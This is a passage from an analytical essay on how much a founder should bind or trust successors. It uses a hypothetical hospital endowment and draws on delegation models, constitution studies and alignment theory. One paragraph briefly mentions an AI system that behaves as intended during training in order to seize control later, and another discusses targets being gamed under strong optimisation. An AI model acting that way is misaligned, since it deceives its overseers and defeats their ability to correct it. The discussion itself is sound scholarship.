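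The researchers didn't wait to see whose predictions came true. Supporters and detractors of the same politician can't both be right about his popularity, so somebody was mistaken, but any one person's confidence might have been justified. A founder risks giving her successors wide discretion because she expects them to use it as she would. The merchant might happily sign the clause about other means because she believes no sensible board would ever want any. She wouldn't be deferring to the board, and she would probably feel cheated if she lived to see the wards close. She can check herself by asking whether she would still sign if she knew that the board would close them.

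Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 poll questions that asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether morality had changed. On 84 per cent of the questions, most respondents said it had got worse. The proportion of respondents who said so was no higher in 2019 than in 1949. Polls of 354,120 people in 59 other countries gave much the same result. The researchers also asked 319 Americans what had caused the decline, and they blamed it both on people getting worse as they aged and on worse people replacing better ones.

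To test whether morality had declined, the researchers examined answers to 107 survey questions about the present, such as whether people had treated the respondent with respect the day before. Pollsters had asked each question at least twice, at least ten years apart, and 4,483,136 people had answered between 1965 and 2020. If people had become less kind, the answers should have become more negative over the years, but they hadn't.

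The researchers suggest that people hear mostly bad news about their contemporaries, while bad events from the past come to feel less bad. If so, people should see little moral decline in the years before they were born, which they can't remember. The researchers found this pattern, and *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* (Transparent Replications, 2024) found it again among 533 new participants. Neither result proves that these two effects cause people to see moral decline.

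Answers could also stay steady during a real decline if people's standards fell along with their behaviour. Someone used to rudeness may call a rude day respectful. This objection is weaker for questions about definite acts, such as how often the respondent had carried a stranger's shopping. The polls also concern everyday kindness and honesty, and a board can have both and still be wrong about practical matters such as drains.

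A founder who feels that trustees aren't what they used to be should give the feeling little weight, because she would probably have it whether or not it was true. Mastroianni and Gilbert also found that this illusion of decline weakens or reverses when people are asked about those they know well. The merchant may therefore trust the friends she appointed in 1810 too much, compared with the strangers who will hold their places in 1910. But some successors really are worse than the people they replaced, and the illusion doesn't rule that out for any particular board.

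### How successors go astray

Defenders of donor intent think this happens regularly. *The Betrayal of Founders*, by Eamonn Butler of the Adam Smith Institute, a British think tank that favours free markets, argues that when founders die, control passes to professional trustees and managers with interests of their own. In his account, a permanent endowment pays for a permanent staff, who want prestige and the approval of people like themselves. They follow whatever ideas are fashionable among such people, and a charter that mentions only "public welfare" does nothing to stop them.

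Butler's examples are weaker than his explanation. The Ford Foundation does seem to have moved a long way from Henry Ford's opinions, but the other two examples are less convincing. The charitable foundation of the financier Ian Fairbairn now supports work on nature, climate and racial justice, which Butler contrasts with the founder's "likely emphasis" on opportunity through free markets. He seems to infer that emphasis largely from how Fairbairn made his money and what the foundation funded at first, but a financier could also have wanted to protect nature. His argument about the University of Buckingham rests mainly on the departure of one vice-chancellor and the appointment of more managerial staff. Butler also chose institutions that he thinks have drifted, so they can't show how often drift happens.

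The mechanism is still worth taking seriously because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Suppose the hospital has nine trustees, five doctors and four merchants, and the majority fills each vacancy with a doctor. Once all the original trustees have left, the board is nine doctors. If they agree unanimously that the endowment should pay for a research laboratory, their nine votes may be little better evidence than the original five, though an outsider might be impressed that nine experienced people agree. The board became unanimous through appointments, without anyone changing their mind or learning anything.

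Self-interest can also bias people without their noticing. Trustees who would enjoy running a larger institution will find arguments for expansion easier to believe, and staff whose posts depend on a programme will notice its successes before its failures. The friars who relaxed Francis's standard of poverty lived more comfortably afterwards. They may have been right that preaching required the change, but the added comfort gave them a motive to believe this whether or not it was true.

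The defenders don't object to every change of means. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, approves of what happened to a home for the blind that the Hurt family endowed in Washington in 1923. Over the years fewer people wanted to live there, because blind people increasingly preferred to live among everyone else. By the mid-1980s the home could no longer do what the family had intended, and the trust began to pay for other programmes for blind people. The fall in demand came from outside the board, and the empty rooms made it obvious. The Roundtable worries more about boards whose members no longer share the founder's values, or have forgotten them.

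### What best explains the change

The Hurt trustees and Butler's professional managers both departed from a founder's plan, so a departure alone can't show whether the founder was wrong. Douglas decides whether a predicted change counts as evidence by asking what would best explain it. A founder can do the same, and should ask whether the most likely cause of the departure would have produced it even if the successors had been mistaken. In the Hurt case, this means asking whether the trustees would want to pipe in water even if the wells were clean.

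Suppose the merchant is 70 per cent sure that the hospital is the better remedy and 30 per cent sure that pipes are. If the trustees would choose pipes 80 per cent of the time when pipes are better, and 20 per cent of the time when they aren't, then learning that they chose pipes should raise her confidence in pipes from 30 to 63 per cent. But suppose the chairman's brother owns the foundry that would make the pipes, and the board would choose them 90 per cent of the time in either case. Its choice should then leave her confidence at 30 per cent. Most boards fall between these two. If the family connection makes the board choose pipes 95 per cent of the time when they are better and 60 per cent when they aren't, her confidence should rise to about 40 per cent.

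Knowing what caused successors to change methods isn't always enough to tell whether that cause tracks the truth. Trustees may lay pipes because it is the fashion, and the fashion may have spread because towns that laid them had less typhoid. Fashion is a fairly good guide if the trustees are copying those results, but not if they are copying the next town's handsome pumping station. Turnover on the board is ambiguous too, since a new trustee may bring either a new prejudice or the board's first knowledge of bacteria.

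Three questions can help to tell the explanations apart. Did the board change its opinion after the typhoid figures came in, or after three new members joined? Do people with nothing to gain agree with it? Has it ever reached a conclusion that lost its members money or standing? The merchant should be slow to blame corruption, since Mastroianni and Gilbert's findings suggest that this explanation will come to mind too easily.

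Even when the explanation for the chairman's opinion is discreditable, it only removes that opinion as evidence. The wells may still be killing people even if his brother owns the foundry. The founder should then ignore the chairman's opinion and look at the map of typhoid cases herself, or ask someone with no relatives in the trade.

She should put the same questions to trustees who want to keep the wards open. The matron would lose her post if the wards closed, and Turgot's hospital managers kept paying their chaplains while they removed beds, so loyalty to a founder's plan can also have causes unrelated to whether the plan works. She should also ask what explains her own opinion. She believes in foul air because the physicians she knows do, and they would have told her the same thing whether fevers came from the air or from the water.

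## Narrow instructions or room for judgement

If the merchant's deed orders a fever hospital and nothing else, her trustees must repeat her mistake about fevers for as long as they obey her. If it lets them spend the money as they think best, they can use whatever they learn over the next hundred years, but they can also spend it on things she wouldn't have wanted. How serious that danger is depends on the gap in aims, the difference between what they try to achieve and what she wanted achieved.

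Governments face the same choice. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives the example of a legislature that can't foresee every need for public spending, and officials who see each need as it arises but may be tempted to overspend. The standard economic model of this problem goes back to Bengt Holmström around 1980 and to Melumad and Shibano in 1991.

### The model

Suppose the deed has to settle only what share of the endowment's income goes to preventing illness, with the rest paying for the wards. The right share is the one the merchant would choose if she knew what the trustees of 1910 will know. In 1810 she has no idea what it will be, so she treats every share between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The trustees will know it exactly, but they care more than she does about people who might fall ill in future and less about people who are already ill. They will therefore always want a share that is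 higher than the right one by an amount b. If b is 0.2 and the right share is 0.5, they will want 0.7.

The founder's loss is the square of the difference between the share her successors spend and the right share, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

If she fixes the share in the deed, her best choice is 0.5, the middle of the range. The right share may be up to 0.5 away from that, and the squared distance averages 1/12, or about 0.083. The trustees' preferences make no difference, because the trustees have nothing to decide.

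If she gives her trustees full discretion, they always miss the right share by b, so she loses b². When b is below about 0.29, that is less than the 1/12 she loses on average with a fixed share. She should therefore prefer full discretion to a fixed share even if they would overspend on prevention by a quarter of the hospital's income.

She can also let them choose freely up to a ceiling, c. If they stop at the ceiling, she can infer only that they would have liked to spend more. The right share must then lie between c − b and 1, a range whose midpoint is (1 + c − b)/2. In these cases, a ceiling above the midpoint is too generous on average, and one below it is too strict. Setting c equal to the midpoint gives c = 1 − b.

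With b at 0.2, the ceiling is 0.8. If the right share is below 0.6, the trustees never reach the ceiling, and she loses 0.04 as before. If it is above 0.6, they stop at 0.8, which is at most 0.2 from the right share and often much closer, so her loss in those cases averages 0.013. Her average loss over all cases is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.013, or about 0.029. For any b up to 0.5, her average loss is b² − 4b³/3.

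| Overshoot (b) | Loss with a fixed share | Loss with full discretion | Best ceiling | Loss with that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

In the last row, the trustees always want to spend at least half the income on prevention, so they always spend exactly half, the most the ceiling allows, and the ceiling has become a fixed instruction. In the first row, they want exactly what the founder wants, so any restriction could only do harm.

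Between those extremes, the merchant and her trustees disagree about how much to spend but agree that prevention deserves more when the facts favour it. A fixed share ignores that agreement, while full discretion uses it but lets the trustees add their 0.2 every time. A ceiling lets them respond to the facts over most of the range and stops them only near the top, where it blocks little justified spending. A ceiling of 0.3 would be too low, because it would prevent some overspending when the right share was 0.2 but hold spending at 0.3 when the right share was 0.9. Whatever the right share, a ceiling of 0.8 leaves her no worse off than full discretion. Jia, citing earlier work by Kováč and Mylovanov, reports that when the possibilities are evenly spread, such a ceiling is the best rule of any kind.

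### A ceiling for the fever hospital

A deed with this ceiling would let the trustees spend up to four-fifths of the income on wells, drains and vaccination, and make them keep the last fifth for nursing. The merchant won't know b in 1810, but if the trustees turn out to share her aim exactly, a ceiling of 0.8 raises her average loss by only 0.003. If they overshoot by 0.4, it cuts her loss from 0.160 to 0.088.

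She may not know whether the trustees will want to spend too much or too little on prevention. Trustees devoted to the wards might want to spend 0.2 too little, and she would need a floor of 0.2 to guard against that. She can write both the floor and the ceiling into the deed without any drawback, because each restricts only the trustees it is meant for.

The plan her trustees propose in 1910 fits the model badly. They want to close the hospital and spend everything on pipes, which a ceiling of 0.8 forbids. In the model, a share slightly below the right one is nearly as good, but a water main that is four-fifths built may help nobody.

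An example from Jia shows how much the case for a ceiling depends on an even spread of possibilities. In the merchant's terms, suppose only two schemes could ever make sense, a dispensary that needs 0.4 of the income and a water main that needs 0.9, and that each is equally likely to be right. The trustees would want to spend 0.1 too much on either. The best ceiling is 0.9, which stops them overspending on the main but lets them spend 0.5 on the dispensary, for an average loss of 0.005. If the deed allowed only 0.4 or 0.9, the merchant would lose nothing, since trustees who wanted 0.5 would choose 0.4 over 0.9. But to write that deed, she would have to know in 1810 what both schemes would cost.

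The size of the endowment is also a kind of ceiling, and it can be useful even when the trustees want far too much of everything. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) covers this case, with successors who make two decisions and overshoot by at least 0.5 on both. If the founder limits each decision separately, she should leave no discretion, but she does better by limiting only the total. Suppose the merchant's trustees must choose one sum for nurses and another for drains, each with a right amount between 0 and 1, and that the two needs are independent. Fixing both sums at 0.5 loses 1/6 on average. Limiting the total to 1 and letting the trustees divide it loses only 1/12, however much they overshoot. They overshoot by the same amount on nurses and drains, so once the total is fixed they agree with her on how to divide it.

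Linking the decisions wouldn't help if the trustees were greedy only about drains. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) shows that, under certain symmetry conditions, it also doesn't help a founder who knows nothing about how the two needs vary together and wants to guard against the worst case. An epidemic, for example, might make both needs large in the same year.

### Founders who can't give odds

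The merchant's assumption that every share is equally likely was convenient, but she had no evidence for it. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a founder who won't assign any odds. She judges each rule by its worst-case regret, the most she could lose under it compared with knowing the facts. In this model, regret is the same squared distance as before, but she now looks at its largest value instead of its average.

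If she can't use lotteries, the best rule by this standard is full discretion when b is 0.5 or less, and a fixed share of 0.5 when b is greater. A fixed share of 0.5 can miss by up to 0.5, so its worst regret is 0.25. Any rule that lets successors respond to the facts lets them miss by at least b in some circumstances, so its worst regret is at least b².

So a founder with no idea of the odds should tolerate a larger gap in aims than one who thinks all the possibilities equally likely, for whom the limit was 0.29. Full discretion goes wrong by the same amount whatever the facts are, but a fixed instruction does worst when they are extreme, and worst-case regret counts only those extreme cases.

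The ceiling of 1 − b has the same worst-case regret as full discretion, so comparing worst cases gives no reason to prefer it. The founder may as well set it anyway, because it never leads to a worse result than full discretion and often leads to a better one.

He and colleagues also find that a lottery can do better than any fixed rule. Suppose b is 0.5. With probability one-third the deed orders a share of exactly 0.25, and otherwise the trustees may choose anything from 0.5 to 1. Whatever the right share is, her expected regret is at most 3/16, or about 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the best rule without a lottery. The best lottery always lets the trustees choose a low default, never lets them go slightly above it, and sometimes offers them a range of much higher shares, with limits drawn at random. The gap above the default rules out small increases, so the trustees must choose between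 the default and a much higher share, which they will want only when the need is great. The researchers compare this to a dean who lets a department make a standard salary offer, and approves a much higher range only for an exceptional candidate.

The lottery seems a poor idea for the merchant. If b is 0.2, it lowers her worst regret only from 0.040 to 0.039. The gain is bigger when b is larger, but it is an average over draws, and she has only one hospital and one deed. If she drew a share of 0.25 from the simple lottery above and the right share was 1, her regret would be 0.56, more than twice the largest regret possible with a fixed share of 0.5.

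The same research also covers founders who don't know b. If the merchant knows only the largest overshoot her trustees might have, she can minimise her worst possible regret by writing the rule as though they had it. This is safe but can be very wasteful, so a founder who thinks most boards will be decent shouldn't write her whole deed for the worst one. Suppose the merchant feared an overshoot of 0.6 and ruled out lotteries. She would then fix the share at 0.5. If the trustees overshot by only 0.1 and the possibilities were evenly spread, she would lose 0.083 on average, compared with 0.010 under full discretion.

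Successors may also respond too little to the facts. McGovern and colleagues call these successors conservative, because they stay closer than the founder would to the point where both sides agree. Such trustees might raise spending on prevention by a tenth when the typhoid figures justified raising it by half. The best rule then makes the middle options less attractive and leaves the bolder ones alone. A ceiling would not help, because these trustees already do too little.

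### Trustees who don't look

In the model, the trustees get the facts for free and are assumed to read them correctly. Real trustees have to pay someone to map the typhoid cases. If the deed fixes everything, they have no reason to, because the map couldn't change what they do. So a narrow deed may also prevent anyone from finding out that its instructions are wrong.

Liu's *Constraining to Motivate* describes a case where more freedom doesn't make people more curious. An official can keep things as they are, make a moderate reform or make a radical one. Some officials share their superior's aims, while others want no change whatever the facts are. The superior decides whether to keep an official before seeing how the policy turns out. An official who changes nothing looks like the second sort, and a radical reform is risky for anyone who hasn't studied the problem. If studying it takes enough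 effort, both sorts choose the moderate reform without finding out whether it is right.

If the superior rules out keeping things as they are, choosing the moderate reform looks suspicious. An official who shares her aims then has more reason to find out whether the radical reform is needed. Ruling out the status quo has this effect only when the effort of finding out is within a certain range, and even then Liu finds that everyone may keep choosing the moderate reform without learning whether the radical one is needed.

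Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion: apart from trivial cases, removing options never makes information more valuable to the person choosing. But his standard is demanding, because the information has to become at least as valuable whatever the person believed beforehand and whatever kind of information it is. In his example, a doctor can leave an injured hand alone or put it in a cast. If she thinks a sprain and a break are equally likely, any evidence helps her choose. If she can also prescribe a cautious treatment of stretching and exercises, weak evidence becomes worthless to her, because she will prescribe the exercises either way. Removing that option would make her value evidence more in that situation, but less in others. Unlike Whitmeyer's doctor, Liu's officials also worry about their reputations.

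The merchant might therefore have reason to forbid a lazy compromise if she could predict it. Trustees who answer to the town council might copy whatever the next town has built, since nobody would blame them for it. But in 1810 she can't know what the next town will build, and a general ban on copying the neighbours would deprive the town of much useful knowledge.

### How long constitutions last

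Founders of states have left written instructions of varying strictness, which their successors have kept or discarded. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, examines what became of them. A 2007 draft of the research, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, covers 792 constitutions adopted by independent states since 1789, of which 192 were still in force in 2006. The researchers considered a constitution to have ended when a government formally suspended it or replaced it without following the constitution's own rules for amendment.

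In the draft, the average constitution lasts 17 years. Half end within 18 years, about 7 per cent last less than two, and only 19 per cent last 50. The book's *Conclusion* gives a life expectancy of 19 years, which happens to match Jefferson's limit.

Ease of amendment had one of the largest effects on how long a constitution lasted. The researchers estimated it from each constitution's own procedure, such as how many bodies had to approve a change and by what majority, and they allowed for wars, coups, wealth and ethnic divisions. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder. Constitutions that courts could review also lasted longer, and the researchers suggest that judges can adapt an old text by reinterpreting it.

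The figures may overstate the effect of these rules, because countries weren't assigned them at random. People who trust each other may be more willing to write lenient amendment rules and also less likely to overthrow their constitution. The United States is a conspicuous exception, with a short constitution that is very hard to amend and has lasted more than two centuries. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, a chapter of the book, compares it to Jeanne Calment, who ate about two pounds of chocolate a week, smoked until she was 117, and lived to 122.

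In the draft, the researchers found that longer constitutions lasted slightly longer. They had expected the opposite, because specific commitments are more likely to get in a ruler's way. By 2009 they counted specificity among the features that help a constitution endure. This only weakly supports narrow instructions, because the draft measured detail by counting words, and a long text can grant powers as well as restrict them. Some texts also grow long because many people helped to write them. Brazil's 1988 constitution ran to 41,404 words after citizens sent in proposals, and the researchers think this involvement made people more willing to defend it.

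Detail and rigidity are also separate choices. The merchant could describe her hospital bed by bed and still let the trustees change the description. If the constitutional evidence applies to hospitals at all, she should worry less about how much she writes and more about whether anyone can alter it.

### Whether survival is success

These results can guide a founder only if she wants her instructions to last. But the researchers argue that flexible constitutions survive because ambitious rulers find it easier to amend them than to replace them. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got their constitutions amended so that they could stand for re-election, and those constitutions count as having survived. Getúlio Vargas, who faced a similar limit in Brazil in the 1930s, declared the constitution void and wrote another. If the founders' aim was to stop presidents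 from staying on, they failed in all four cases.

A constitution can outlive its founder's aim. General Pinochet commissioned Chile's 1980 constitution to make his authoritarian government permanent, and it survived, heavily amended, as the constitution of a democracy. Most people would call that a good result, but it isn't what he wanted. A study of survival would count it as a success, along with Francis's Rule about money, which the friars kept to the letter.

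Elkins and colleagues say that a constitution's long life isn't an end in itself, and they accept that some constitutions deserve replacement. They still suspect that endurance is usually good. People need time to learn the rules before they can defend them, and parties and central banks develop around a settled text. Countries whose constitutions had lasted more than 17 years received about four times as much foreign investment as the others, though the researchers note that this doesn't show which caused which.

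These benefits matter less to the merchant. A constitution is useful partly because it stays the same, so people who disagree about everything else can rely on it. Her nurses and patients would like some notice of any change, but the town gets little from a hospital's permanence in itself. If the fever hospital is still open under its original deed in 1910, and most of its patients have typhoid from the same few streets, the fact that it has lasted a hundred years is no evidence that she wrote the deed well.

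## What changes when successors are more capable

So far the merchant's trustees have had ordinary abilities. They know more than she did because a century has passed, but she could have followed their map of the typhoid cases, and they can do only what a hospital board can do. Suppose instead that the board of 1910 includes a leading bacteriologist and the best engineer in the county, and that the endowment has grown until it could pay to rebuild half the town. It is tempting to argue:

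1. More capable people choose better means to any aim.
2. These trustees have the merchant's aim.
3. They disagree with her only about means.
4. So the more capable they are, the more she should defer to them.

Much recent writing on this argument is about AI systems that may become far more capable than the people who build them, but the argument has the same structure for a hospital board.

As successors become more capable, it becomes harder to claim that they and the founder disagree only about means. A board that can rebuild half the town might end the typhoid by pulling down the streets where it occurs and moving the residents to new houses on the hill. The merchant wanted less illness, but she may also have wanted people to keep their neighbours and workshops. She wouldn't have written that down, because no fever hospital could have taken those things away.

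### Knowledge, reasoning and power

"Capable" can mean that someone knows more, reasons better or has more power. Better knowledge and reasoning are grounds for trusting a person's choice of means, but power isn't. An engineer's clerk who inherits a fortune can build a bigger reservoir, but his opinion about where to put it is no better. When Beryl Buck's oil shares soared in value, the people spending the money could do far more with it, but they didn't understand Marin County any better.

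Successors who have more power often have better judgement too, so the two are easy to confuse. A board that has rebuilt three other towns has presumably learned something about drains, and the merchant should give it credit for that. But even real expertise covers only some subjects. The bacteriologist may be right about typhoid and very poor at predicting whether families will give up a free well for a tap they have to pay for.

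A founder can also have reason to fear able successors. The political scientist Gehlbach argues that dictators generally recruit helpers who are neither too incompetent nor too competent, because a very able helper might seize power. He calls this the Molotov Principle, after Stalin's right-hand man. Nobody can overthrow the merchant, but a board clever enough to find a better remedy could probably also get around her deed.

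### Adding error and reach to the loss

In the earlier model of discretion, the merchant's loss was 0.04 when trustees always spent 0.2 more on prevention than her target, compared with 0.083 under a fixed share. That model assumed trustees never misjudge the facts, but real trustees do. If they miss their own target by an error e, they miss hers by 0.2 + e, and her loss is the square of that, 0.04 + 0.4e + e². If their errors above and below their target average out to zero, so does the middle term, and her average loss is 0.04 + v, where v is the average of e².

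If v is 0.06, the successors typically miss by about a quarter of the income. The founder would lose 0.10 by deferring, so she should keep the fixed share. If v is 0.01, they typically miss by a tenth and she would lose only 0.05, so she should defer. So far, this supports the argument from capability.

But discretion may also increase how much the successors' decisions affect. If a mistake does k times as much damage under a free board as under a fixed share, the founder's loss is k × (squared gap + v).

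| Arrangement | Squared gap | v | k | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | – | – | – | 0.083 |
| Discretion, poor knowledge | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Discretion, good knowledge | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Discretion, good knowledge, double reach | 0.04 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Same, but with no gap in aims | 0 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 |

Doubling the trustees' reach cancels everything the founder gained from their better knowledge. Even if their knowledge were perfect (v = 0), she would do worse than under the fixed share once their reach had slightly more than doubled. If their aims matched hers exactly, she could accept eight times the reach.

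This comparison leaves out the good that greater reach can do. Suppose a perfect decision is worth 0.1 to the town at ordinary reach and 0.2 at double reach. The fixed share yields 0.1 − 0.083, or 0.017, while the well-informed board with double reach yields 0.2 − 0.10, or 0.10, so the merchant should defer after all. With these figures, the board with double reach beats the fixed share whenever a perfect decision at ordinary reach is worth more than about 0.017. The merchant therefore can't decide whether to defer by considering only the possible mistakes.

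Herrmann and colleagues show that a delegate's reach, meaning the options he may come across, can help or harm the person delegating. In one example, Alice comes across one of three boxes at random and decides whether to open it, knowing what it might contain. Her delegate, Bob, has the same beliefs and values, but he may also come across two other boxes that never contain a loss. Alice gains about 0.67 on average by deciding for herself and 1.9 by sending Bob. If his worst option were better than her best one, she would do better by sending him even if he were trying to harm her. But if he could come across much worse boxes, she might do better to keep the decision, even though he shares her values.

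They also describe a delegate whose extra knowledge doesn't make up for his different aims. Alice lets Bob decide whether to open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. She would gain 2 on average by always opening it herself. Before deciding, Bob learns one of the two amounts the box doesn't hold. If he shared her aims, this would raise her average to 2.33. But opening the box also brings him either a private benefit of 4 or a private cost of 3, with equal probability. He therefore sometimes opens the box when she would want it shut and sometimes leaves it shut when she would want it open. Her average is then about 1.92, which is less than she would gain without him.

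### When a small gap grows

The loss formula also assumes that the gap in aims stays the same as trustees become more capable. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a reason to doubt this. It surveys the theory of agents, human or artificial, that are part of the world they act on, and warns that pursuing a stated goal very hard magnifies small differences between that goal and what the person who stated it wanted. This is a form of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

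Suppose the merchant's deed requires the trustees to reduce the number of fever cases in the town's register. This target is sensible for a weak board, whose easiest way to reduce the number is to clean the wells. A board with more ingenuity and influence might find that the number falls fastest if doctors charge a guinea for a diagnosis, because fewer cases would then be recorded. Demski and Garrabrant find this pattern especially worrying because the target may show no sign of failing while people pursue it weakly. In the loss formula, if greater ability widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.3, the merchant's loss under the well-informed board would be 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.10, even if the board's reach did not increase.

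One proposed remedy, called quantilization, is to try less hard. The merchant could list all the schemes that similar towns had adopted, rank them by how much they were expected to reduce the register, keep the top tenth and have the trustees draw one at random. If the estimates are too high by an average of two cases a year across the whole list, the estimate for the scheme they draw will be too high by at most twenty on average, because at worst all the error lies in the top tenth. If they instead picked the top scheme out of a thousand, its estimate could be too high by 2,000.

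Demski and Garrabrant point out that it is unclear where a trustworthy list would come from. Successors who work this way also have no particular reason to make their own successors do the same. For the merchant, a list drawn up in 1810 would also leave out every remedy invented later, and such remedies are the main reason to want able successors.

### Trusting choices one can't predict

A founder can't check more capable successors by whether they choose what she would have chosen. If the merchant could predict what the board of 1910 would do about every outbreak, she would already know most of what it knew and could write the answers into her deed. When she can't predict its choices, a surprising decision may be a blunder or the improvement she was hoping for.

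In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how a machine that improves itself could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent should be able to trust its future self to use its intelligence to pursue the same goals, without predicting exactly what that self will do. People do this routinely. A driver going to a new city plans the route beforehand but decides each turn of the wheel while driving.

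The web article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe its moves were aimed at winning. The merchant can't inspect a trustee's mind like that, but she can get a rougher idea of what the trustees are trying to do by finding out who appoints them, who pays them and what they lose if more people fall ill.

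She can also look at their record, particularly at decisions where they had to give something up to serve her aim. But this evidence gets weaker as successors become more capable. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that a board is loyal, and that a loyal board would pass a test of its honesty 95 per cent of the time. If a disloyal board would pass 30 per cent of the time, a pass should raise her confidence to 93 per cent. If a more capable disloyal board would pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass should raise it only to 81 per cent. Demski and Garrabrant mention an extreme case, in which an AI system behaves as intended during training because it plans to take control afterwards.

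They also describe two ways in which trust in a future self can go wrong. The logician Martin Löb showed that if a formal system can prove that a claim is true if it is provable, the system can already prove the claim. A system that accepted all its own proofs as reliable could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. Agents that trust their future selves for no reason avoid this contradiction, but they may put off a task forever because they can always do it later. The merchant doesn't need formal proof before she trusts anyone, so Löb's theorem matters little to her. But she should worry about delay, because if each board leaves the pipes to the next one because the next will know more, nobody will ever lay them.

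Loyal successors face a different problem, which Demski and Garrabrant compare to helping a toddler get what it wants. The toddler may be thinking in terms that make no sense, and a clever adult can make it appear to want almost anything by choosing the right questions. An able board reading the merchant's deed could likewise make her remarks about foul air appear to support almost any aim, and might not notice that its choice of questions had shaped the answer.

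### Choosing the delegate with the closest aims

If evidence about aims matters so much, a founder might choose the successors whose aims are nearest to hers, which political scientists call the ally principle. *Theories of Delegation* (Hammond, Glazer and Bendor, 2001) includes it among the main themes of its survey. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) says that the standard models support it when the candidates differ only in their aims. In the loss formula, two boards with the same v and the same reach differ only in their squared gap, so the closer board always produces the smaller loss.

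Greater competence can outweigh a larger gap. Suppose the merchant could appoint either her cousins, who have a gap of only 0.1 but guess badly (v = 0.08), or engineers, who have a gap of 0.2 but guess well (v = 0.01). Adding the squared gap to v gives a loss of 0.09 with the cousins and 0.05 with the engineers. She should choose the engineers, although they care less about the wards than she does.

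*Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) is the usual source for such exceptions. In Jo's summary, the principle holds when all the candidates are fully informed, but not when they differ in capacity or lack some relevant information. Bendor and Meirowitz also argue that surprisingly many results in this field depend on a neglected assumption, that uncertainty is the same for every policy. This assumption fails for the merchant's trustees, who know roughly what the wards achieve but much less about what the pipes would do.

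*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) finds that the rule can also fail when only a limited number of situations can arise and the gap in aims is moderate. In its model, the person delegating may prefer an amateur.

Jo adds an exception that doesn't depend on competence. In her model, a subordinate makes an initial decision, and the boss can change it only at some cost. Suppose the hospital's matron wants to spend 0.4 more on the wards than the merchant does, and the chairman will overrule her only if her figure is more than 0.2 from his own. If he wants exactly what the merchant wants, the matron will ask for 0.2 more than that and get it. If he wants to spend 0.2 less than the merchant does, the most she can get is exactly what the merchant wants. The merchant should therefore appoint a chairman whose preferences differ from her own in the opposite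 direction from the staff's.

The evidence from real governments is indirect, because researchers have no good measure of what agencies want. They mostly test whether legislatures delegate more when the same party controls both the legislature and the executive. Jo reports that one study of the US Congress found more delegation in that case, while another, of a state welfare programme between 1935 and 1996, found no connection.

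### Whether capable successors will be good ones

A founder might hope that she won't have to choose, because the people who end up with the most influence will tend to have good aims. *Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013) argues for a similar claim about society as a whole. That claim would matter to a founder whose aim is as broad as Rockefeller's, the well-being of mankind.

Christiano argues that competition favours the patient, not the selfish as many people fear. Anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive and gather resources, whatever they want them for, so someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will compete as hard as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Patient investors end up richer, and people who care what government will be like in a hundred years will use their influence to shape it, while others use theirs to win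 today. He expects that after a thousand years, the most influential values will be those of people who cared about that distant time.

He also thinks people's wishes for the distant future are mostly altruistic. He guesses that combining humanity's long-term values through successful bargaining would produce a result worse than his own ideal by perhaps a factor of ten, but probably not by a factor of a thousand.

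Christiano accepts that history hasn't worked like this, partly because people can't copy their values into their successors. He gives the example of a foundation, which must hire new staff to last, so its values slowly drift back towards those of the people available to hire. He expects this to change if people learn to choose the values of the machines they build. So even if he is right about the distant future, that gives the merchant little reason to worry less about her board. When a reader objected that he was assuming such machines would get altruistic values and keep them, Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition. He thought people would probably handle it, but put the chance above 50 per cent, not as high as 90.

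Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, challenges each step. He models how groups with different values grow, starting with altruists who care about the long term and share Christiano's values. If these altruists begin as 1 per cent of the population, everyone else thinks short-term, and the altruists' values spread 50 per cent faster per year, they make up about 60 per cent after ten years. But some people who care intensely about the future are fanatics. Crawford adds a fanatical group that begins at 0.2 per cent and spreads 20 per cent faster than the altruists. The altruists' share then peaks at just over 20 per cent and declines.

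These growth rates are invented, and Crawford admits that no group is likely to keep such an advantage forever. He thinks altruism appeals to more people in peaceful times, while fanatics recruit well in times of fear. He concludes that nobody has a principled way to estimate the rates, so Christiano shouldn't be confident. That seems right, and it means a founder can't take successors' patience and ability as evidence that they share her aim.

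Crawford also doubts that patient altruists will outdo people who think only about the present. Altruists hesitate because they know that drastic action could have terrible consequences and that they might reject their present values after more thought. People with short-term goals can reshape institutions for centuries without much thought. Even if the altruists gained control, they might fail to build machines that shared their values, or might succeed and later regret those values.

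### The case for handing over to better judges

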